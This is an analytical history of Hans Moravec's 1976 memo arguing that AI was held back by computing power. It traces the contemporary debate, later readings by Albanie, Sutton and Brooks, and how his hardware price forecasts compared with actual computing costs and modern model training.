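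Moravec answered that those researchers had tried to skim off the conscious surface of human thought. He said that most of intelligence is unconscious and needs trillions of operations a second and terabytes of accumulated knowledge. Hanson asked whether faster hardware would also determine how quickly that knowledge could be acquired. Moravec allowed that other bottlenecks would appear if a few researchers suddenly received an enormous amount of computing power, but he thought that computing power was the limit under current conditions. He also expected larger systems to need much more data gathering, which he hoped a commercial robot industry would pay for. This comes close to granting Hanson's point, since Moravec was relying on something besides faster processors to supply the knowledge.

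Another commenter, Wlodzislaw Duch, who worked on computational intelligence in Poland, said that an intelligent machine needed the right structure as well as speed. Moravec asked in reply whether a mouse could achieve human intelligence. A mouse's brain is only a thousand times smaller than ours, and he now estimated that AI had originally been short of computing power by a factor of a hundred million. This is a good argument against the view that clever programming can make up for any lack of power, but Duch had not claimed that.

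### The date and the online copy

The memo's title page is dated 12 May 1976, but Moravec's publication list puts it under May 1975, among his informal reports, and the online copy is in a folder labelled 1975. The 1976 date is almost certainly right, because Moravec cited magazine articles from January, February and March 1976 and included a calculator price from that year. McCarthy commented 17 days after the title-page date and quoted the sentence about brute force exactly as it appears in the surviving text.

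The memo cites an IBM research report by the physicist Rolf Landauer dated June 1976, which is later than even the title page's date of May 1976. Moravec may have known the report was coming, or he may have added the reference afterwards, in which case the online text is slightly later than its title page indicates.

The copy people now read is on a server at Carnegie Mellon University, where Moravec later worked. It was probably there by 2000, because the Internet Archive captured his 1977 essay from the same set of folders on 29 August that year.

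In the memo, Moravec wrote "With enough power anything will fly", and he called underpowered flight heartbreakingly difficult. Online readers have sometimes changed this in retelling it. One common version replaces "power" with "horsepower" and turns the difficulty into a claim that AI is impossible below some threshold of computing power.

### Albanie, Sutton and Brooks

The most enthusiastic recent reader is Samuel Albanie, who works on evaluating AI systems. His *Reflections on 2025* (2025), dated 30 December according to New Savanna's *The compute theory of everything* (2026), presents the memo as the origin of what he calls the "Compute Theory of Everything". As a computer vision researcher at Oxford, Albanie spent months designing specialised neural network structures. In early 2021 a simple system beat his approach because its developers had used far more computation to train it. He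 came across the memo soon afterwards.

Albanie's summary is lively and mostly fair, but not always exact. He correctly quotes Moravec's description of the shortage as "a major distorting influence in current work". Moravec also said that researchers worried about losing money, but the phrase "for fear of reduced funding", which Albanie puts in quotation marks, is not in the memo. In Albanie's version, an octopus unscrews a bottle to reach a lobster. Moravec described two films, and in the one with the lobster the octopus pulls out a cork. Albanie also added the ornithopters, aircraft with flapping wings, to stand for the rest of the field.

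More importantly, Albanie reads Moravec as saying that intelligence is a matter of processing power. In 1976 Moravec called power "an essential ingredient" and expected progress to come from incremental improvements and occasional insights as well. His claim is weaker than the one Albanie attributes to him, and easier to defend.

Albanie connects the memo with "The Bitter Lesson", a 2019 essay by Richard Sutton, who is known for his work on reinforcement learning, where programs learn by trial and error. Economist Writing Every Day's *Learning the Bitter Lesson at EconLog* (2026) summarises the essay's argument that researchers keep expecting specialised human expertise to bring the next advance, but methods that scale with computation repeatedly outperform methods built on that expertise. In chess, for example, brute-force search on special hardware beat programs that relied on human knowledge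 of the game.

Sutton's argument clearly resembles Moravec's, but that is not evidence that Sutton had read the memo. He could have reached the same conclusion from the later history of AI, which supplied his examples. When McCarthy denied that there were known brute-force solutions, Moravec had no list to give him. Sutton could name two general methods, search and learning, and point to problems on which they had worked.

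The roboticist Rodney Brooks replied to Sutton a week later in *A Better Lesson*. He argued that people had moved human ingenuity elsewhere rather than removing it from these systems. For instance, people designed the front end that lets image-labelling networks recognise an object anywhere in the picture. Brooks thought that without it, a network would need many orders of magnitude more computation to learn the same thing. He also described a network for self-driving cars that mistook a stop sign with some tape on it for a 45 mph speed-limit sign. A person would know that stop signs are red. Engineers could build in a way to recognise colours under different lighting, or collect and label enough examples to teach it, but Brooks counted both as putting in human knowledge.

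He also complained that training was becoming too expensive for university departments, that improvements in chips were slowing down, and that a self-driving car needed about 2,500 watts for computing, compared with 20 for a human brain.

Brooks was right that people still had to design the networks and choose the data. But a good way of training a network can help with thousands of tasks, far more than a rule about the colour of stop signs can. The system that overtook Albanie's work did so in vision, the subject of Brooks's main examples and of Moravec's original complaint, and it needed less special design than the work it replaced. Brooks's warnings about cost have not held up well either. Albanie was writing after six more years of growth in computing, and he expected hardware to be vastly more powerful within a few years than the clusters of 2025.

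Gwern (2026) links to the memo in *30 Questions for Hans Moravec*, a set of interview questions, and asks what convinced Moravec in the 1970s that computing power came first. Another question, which an AI model drafted, is whether McCarthy was simply wrong, or right about theory and wrong about scale.

In 1976, Moravec and McCarthy both assumed that people would write the programs, whatever the hardware. Huxiu's *40年前他最早预测对了AI的发展，最近他终于又说话了* (2026), a Chinese-language article about a new interview with Moravec, reports that he now considers this his main mistake. At 77, he thinks AI has broadly followed the course he predicted. But he expected programmers to build it from modules, each coded for a particular function. He did not foresee that neural networks would develop their abilities from data, or that they would pass the Turing test so soon.

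## How the projections compared with events

The price of computing fell sharply between 1976 and 1986, but much less than Moravec had forecast, and his starting price was also much too low. A trillion operations a second, roughly equivalent to a million KA-10s, first became available for a million dollars between 2000 and 2003, when AI was still far from human level.

### The price of computing, 1976 to 1986

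The memo's forecast required computing to become 1,000 times cheaper in ten years. In *Power and Presence* (1998), Moravec estimated that computer power had doubled every two years in the 1970s and every 18 months in the 1980s. On those figures, price-performance doubled twice from 1976 to 1980 and four more times by 1986, a 64-fold improvement, so the forecast was about 16 times too high.

The economist William Nordhaus reached a similar rate after checking Moravec's data on old computers against original documents, because some of the data was wrong and little of it had sources. He found in *The Progress of Computing* (2002) that computer power had grown by close to 50 per cent a year since 1940, or by a factor of 58 in ten years. This makes a factor of 1,000 in one decade very unlikely, though an average over six decades can't rule it out.

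Even the memo's "usual" rate of tenfold every five years, or doubling every 18 months, was a little fast for the 1970s. Moravec had based it mostly on the price of transistors, but computers contain many other components. The burst of extra progress he expected from microprocessors came later. He thought computer power was doubling every year by the late 1990s, a thousandfold increase per decade.

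Moravec's starting price was a bigger problem. The memo gave $1,000 as the 1976 price of a machine nearly as powerful as a KA-10. By his later account, 1 MIPS cost $100,000 in the VAX minicomputers that AI groups bought in the early 1980s and about $10,000 in a Sun workstation a few years later. The price fell to $1,000 only in 1990, in a cheap personal computer.

Moravec had noticed the problem by 1978, when he wrote in *The Endless Frontier and The Thinking Machine* that machines priced like the PDP-10 had become ten times as fast, and that $10 million would buy a scientific computer more than 100 times as fast. Computing power equal to a KA-10's therefore cost roughly $50,000 to $100,000. He calculated that enough of the large machines to match a human would cost $100 billion, "an offer easily refused." At the memo's prices, a million small machines would have cost $1 billion.

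The comparison is slightly unfair to Moravec, who priced a bare processor and memory bought in bulk, while a VAX or a Sun was a complete system. But a thousand processors working together also need power supplies, disks and a network. The LSI-11 also handled only 16 bits at a time, compared with the KA-10's 36, so it needed several instructions for some work that the KA-10 did in one.

The forecast was that 1 MIPS would cost a dollar in 1986, but it cost around $10,000. Slower progress than forecast explains a factor of 16 of that difference, and the error in the starting price explains the remaining factor of about 600. The 1978 figures imply a smaller error in the starting price, so these prices are only rough, but the starting price was clearly the larger error.

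### A trillion operations a second for a million dollars

In a press release from the early 2000s, the University of Kentucky said that a decade earlier, supercomputers had cost about $1 million for every billion operations per second. At that price, a machine capable of a trillion operations per second would have cost $1 billion. Researchers then learned to build clusters from ordinary PCs, and the price fell about a thousandfold in ten years.

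| Cluster | Date | Cost | Measured operations a second | Cost per trillion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bunyip | 2000 | $150,913 | 163 billion | $0.92 million |
| Space Simulator, Los Alamos | October 2002 | $483,855 | 665 billion | $0.73 million |
| Virginia Tech | November 2003 | $5.2 million | 10.28 trillion | $0.51 million |

Bunyip was a cluster of 196 Pentium III processors that researchers used in 2000 to train a neural network to recognise printed Japanese characters. The price comes from *92c/MFlops/s, Ultra-Large-Scale Neural-Network Training on a PIII Cluster* (2019), which describes that work. The price is for low-precision arithmetic, but at the higher precision that scientists normally use, a trillion operations a second would have cost $2.16 million.

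Warren, Fryer and Goda (2003), in *The Space Simulator*, described a cluster of 294 small PCs that they had bought to simulate supernovae. They believed it was the first machine among the world's 500 fastest to cost less than a dollar per million operations a second, or a million dollars per trillion. It fell short of a trillion operations a second, so reaching that speed would have taken two such clusters. The Virginia Tech cluster passed a trillion easily. R&D World's *Virginia Tech Builds 10 TeraFlop Computer* (2003) gave its price as $5.2 million, while Moravec remembered about $6 million and dated the cluster to 2004.

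Moravec's own prices lead to the same period. If 1 MIPS cost $1,000 in 1990 and the price halved every year, it reached a dollar in 2000. That is 14 to 17 years later than forecast. US prices roughly tripled over this time, and adjusting for that would make the date a year or two earlier.

These machines' operations are not quite the same as KA-10 instructions. Linpack, the test used for the Los Alamos and Virginia Tech clusters, counts arithmetic operations while a computer solves a large set of linear equations, whereas a KA-10 instruction might only move a number from one place to another. Linpack's regular work suits a cluster well, but the Los Alamos machine still managed only about half of the theoretical peak listed for it by TOP500, which ranks supercomputers. Nordhaus compared rating computers by MIPS to rating an engine by its revolutions per minute. Because prices were halving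 every year, an error of a factor of four in either direction would move the date by about two years.

Nordhaus (2007), in *Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing*, used a later version of the memo's information measure to compare early machines. Calculating it requires only a few facts, such as the time a machine takes to add and multiply, which are available for nearly every computer since 1940. He used other measures for newer machines because Moravec's leaves out many of their operations and the benefits of better software.

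### Getting the processors to work together

Moravec assumed in the memo that many processors could combine into one powerful machine, but communication delays spoiled his 1992 trial of the Connection Machine. In his replies to Hanson, he attributed the delays to combining a grid of robot sensor readings with a grid map, because the alignment between the two kept changing. He tried half a dozen arrangements, but none solved the problem. He wrote that other users had the same trouble and that the machines in AI laboratories saw little use.

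Moravec thought this was typical of special hardware for AI. It usually took about five years to become usable, and by then ordinary computers were just as fast and cost less. A later Connection Machine had a more flexible network, but even the smallest cost a few million dollars. He had better luck running learning programs on a few dozen of his colleagues' workstations over the holidays. He could not control a robot that way, because people complained when their computers slowed down.

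The clusters of the early 2000s did better, and they support Moravec's expectation that a network would cost about as much as the processors it connected. At Los Alamos, switches and network cards took 44 per cent of the budget. The connection between the two main switches still limited programs that used more than about 256 processors, so spending more on processors did not automatically improve a machine's performance in proportion.

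### Moravec's later forecasts

Moravec revised the forecast several times. He raised his estimate of the computing power equivalent to a brain and changed the price at which he expected people to use that much computing power.

| Forecast | Operations a second | Price | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1976 memo | 1 trillion | $1 million | 1986 |
| 1978 essay | 1 trillion | $10 million | By the 21st century |
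| *Mind Children* (1988) | 10 trillion | $10 million | Before 2010 |
| *Mind Children* (1988) | 10 trillion | $1,000 | By 2030 |
| 1998 paper | 100 trillion | $1,000 | 2020s |
| 2004 retrospective | 100 trillion | $1,000 | About 2030 |

For his first book, *Mind Children*, Moravec worked out how much computing a program needs to match the retina and scaled that up to the whole brain by number of neurons, which gave ten trillion operations a second. *The Universal Robot* (1991) still used that figure. In 1998 he scaled up by volume instead. A vision program needed about 100 instructions to detect an edge or a movement, and the retina makes a million such detections ten times a second, so matching it takes 1,000 MIPS. The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, which gives 100 million MIPS, or 100 trillion instructions a second.

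The later hardware forecasts were much more accurate than the memo's. According to the 1998 paper, the largest supercomputers of the time did a few trillion operations a second and cost tens of millions of dollars, so the 1978 forecast was about right. Virginia Tech met the first *Mind Children* forecast in 2003 at half the forecast price. In 2022 Nvidia released the RTX 4090, a $1,599 graphics card that could do about 83 trillion low-precision operations a second, which nearly meets the 1998 forecast. Moravec still extrapolated prices in these later forecasts, but he no longer expected a sudden hundredfold fall, and he started from what computers really cost.

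In 2004 Moravec remembered the forecast differently. He wrote that he had expected an effort on the scale of the Apollo programme to connect a million microprocessors within ten years for "a few billion dollars", and that he moved the date back when no such project appeared. But in the 1976 memo he wrote that a million dollars should be enough in ten years, and he relied on the market, not a government project, to bring the price down. He may have been remembering the cost of buying a million machines immediately, which was a billion dollars by the memo's figures. The 2004 version makes the forecast look better because it attributes the failure to a lack of funding, when in fact the memo's price forecast was wrong. At mid-1980s workstation prices, a million MIPS would have cost about $10 billion.

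### Hardware without human-level AI

The memo predicted when human-equivalent hardware would be affordable. It gave no date for a program to run on that hardware, but Moravec clearly expected one to follow fairly soon. In the 1978 essay he noted that evolution had taken about 300 million years to get from the first neurons to worms, the same again to reach simple vertebrates, and the same again to reach humans. Technology had gone from electronic switches in 1920 to computers in 1950 and, he thought, would reach semi-intelligent machines by 1980. By analogy, he expected "truly smart machines" by 2010. Two 30-year steps are a weak basis for a forecast, and the second was not quite over when he wrote.

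Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, had already shown that the memo's trillion was not enough. It examined positions about as fast as a general-purpose computer with 3 million MIPS would have. By the memo's measure, this made it three times as powerful as a human, yet it could only play chess. Moravec's revised estimate made it a thirtieth as powerful as a human. He suggested that Kasparov could apply about the same fraction of his brainpower to chess, though he had no independent way to measure how efficiently a brain plays chess.

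As computing became cheaper, AI researchers bought less expensive machines rather than more powerful ones. By Moravec's account, they had $10 million machines in the mid-1960s, $1 million machines in the 1970s, $100,000 minicomputers in the early 1980s and $10,000 workstations by the end of that decade. The budget for each machine fell about as fast as the price of computing, so programs still ran at about 1 MIPS, though many more people had a computer to run them on. A million-dollar machine would therefore have been unusual in an AI laboratory in 1986, even if the memo had been right about what it could do.

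After 1990 the power available to AI programs began doubling every year, and Moravec thought the results supported him. A 1 MIPS computer could follow a white line, while a 100 MIPS computer could follow a road. Programs that read printed text relied on hand-designed detectors for the parts of each letter at 10 MIPS, but could learn new typefaces from examples at 100 MIPS. In 1998 he expected learning to become more important as computers grew more powerful, which is closer to what happened than the hand-written programs he had imagined in 1976.

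By late 2026 AI systems can hold a conversation on almost any subject, write software, interpret photographs and prove difficult theorems. Robots have improved more slowly, although driverless taxis carry passengers in several cities. Moravec had predicted roughly this order. In a 1998 paper he compared advancing computers to a flood that had covered arithmetic and was reaching the foothills of chess and theorem proving, with movement, hand-eye coordination and social interaction on the highest peaks. Social interaction, at least in writing, turned out to be easier than he thought.

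### Running a model and training it

The memo estimated the computing needed to run a mind but not the computing needed to create one. The two differ greatly for GPT-3, the language model OpenAI released in 2020. It has 175 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training, and performs about two operations per parameter for each word or part of a word it produces. A machine doing a trillion operations a second could run it at almost three words or word parts a second, a little slower than speech. Training it took about 3 × 10^23 operations, which would take the same machine about 10,000 years. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks computing in AI, estimates that training GPT-4 took about 2 × 10^25 operations, and developers have used still more for later models.

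Moravec had come close to this idea by 1998. He expected large computers at a factory, perhaps 1,000 times as powerful as the one inside a robot, to learn from large sets of examples and then copy the results into every robot. He estimated 100 trillion operations a second for each robot, so the factory computer would do 10^17, enough to train GPT-3 in about 36 days. A factory computer 1,000 times as powerful as the memo's estimate of a human brain would have needed ten years.

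McCarthy's claim that the computers of 1976 were already fast enough looks much worse. Even if it had somewhere to store GPT-3, a KA-10 would need about four days to produce one word of output and ten billion years to train the model. A far more efficient program might exist, but nobody has found one in fifty years. But McCarthy was right to doubt, in his comments on the memo, that the ideas of 1976 would be enough. The transformer, the network design behind GPT-3 and its successors, dates from 2017.

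In *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024), Anson Ho, Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues tried to separate the contributions of better methods and increased computing. They compared more than 200 results from language models published between 2012 and 2023. Better methods halved the computing needed to reach a given level of performance about every eight months, which was faster than hardware improved. But developers increased the computing they used so quickly that this contributed even more to the overall gain.

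This favours Moravec's view that computing power contributed more, though the new ideas McCarthy called for also account for a large share. The two contributions are hard to separate, because researchers found many of the better methods through experiments that slower computers could not have run. Moravec had argued for this kind of research in the memo. Because the study covers only 2012 to 2023, it is weaker evidence about the decades before, when AI programs had about 1 MIPS and nobody could try most of these methods at a useful scale.

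### Yudkowsky's criticism

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer and researcher on AI risk, criticised forecasts of this kind in a 2021 essay, *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*. According to the essay, Moravec predicted in *Mind Children* that strong AI would arrive in about 2010. Yudkowsky mainly objected that a brain and an AI program use computing so differently that the amount one needs is a poor guide to the amount the other needs. He pointed out that a brain also runs on about 20 watts, and nobody would forecast AI for the year when a computer could first draw 20 watts. Better methods keep reducing the computing that AI needs, so there is no fixed amount to wait for.

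Several readers replied that he had misread the book. In the passage with the 2010 date, Moravec predicts that a $10 million supercomputer will have the computing power by then, and a $1,000 personal computer by 2030. One reader took this to mean that AI would transform the world sometime between the two dates. Another cited a heading that predicted human equivalence in 40 years, or by 2028, although that passage also seems to be about computing power. Moravec did expect machines to surpass people in every important way within 50 years, or by 2038.

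The replies are right about *Mind Children*. Moravec did once predict smart machines by 2010, but he did so in the 1978 essay and based the prediction on the pace of evolution. The replies do not vindicate the 1976 memo, whose hardware date was wrong on any reading, and they do not answer Yudkowsky's main objection. By the memo's own measure, the hardware arrived about two decades before AI systems with comparable abilities, which supports his objection. Moravec's 1998 estimate was more accurate, because 100 trillion operations a second became cheap in the same decade that AI became widely capable. But developers needed far more computing power than that to train the systems, so part of the agreement is probably luck.
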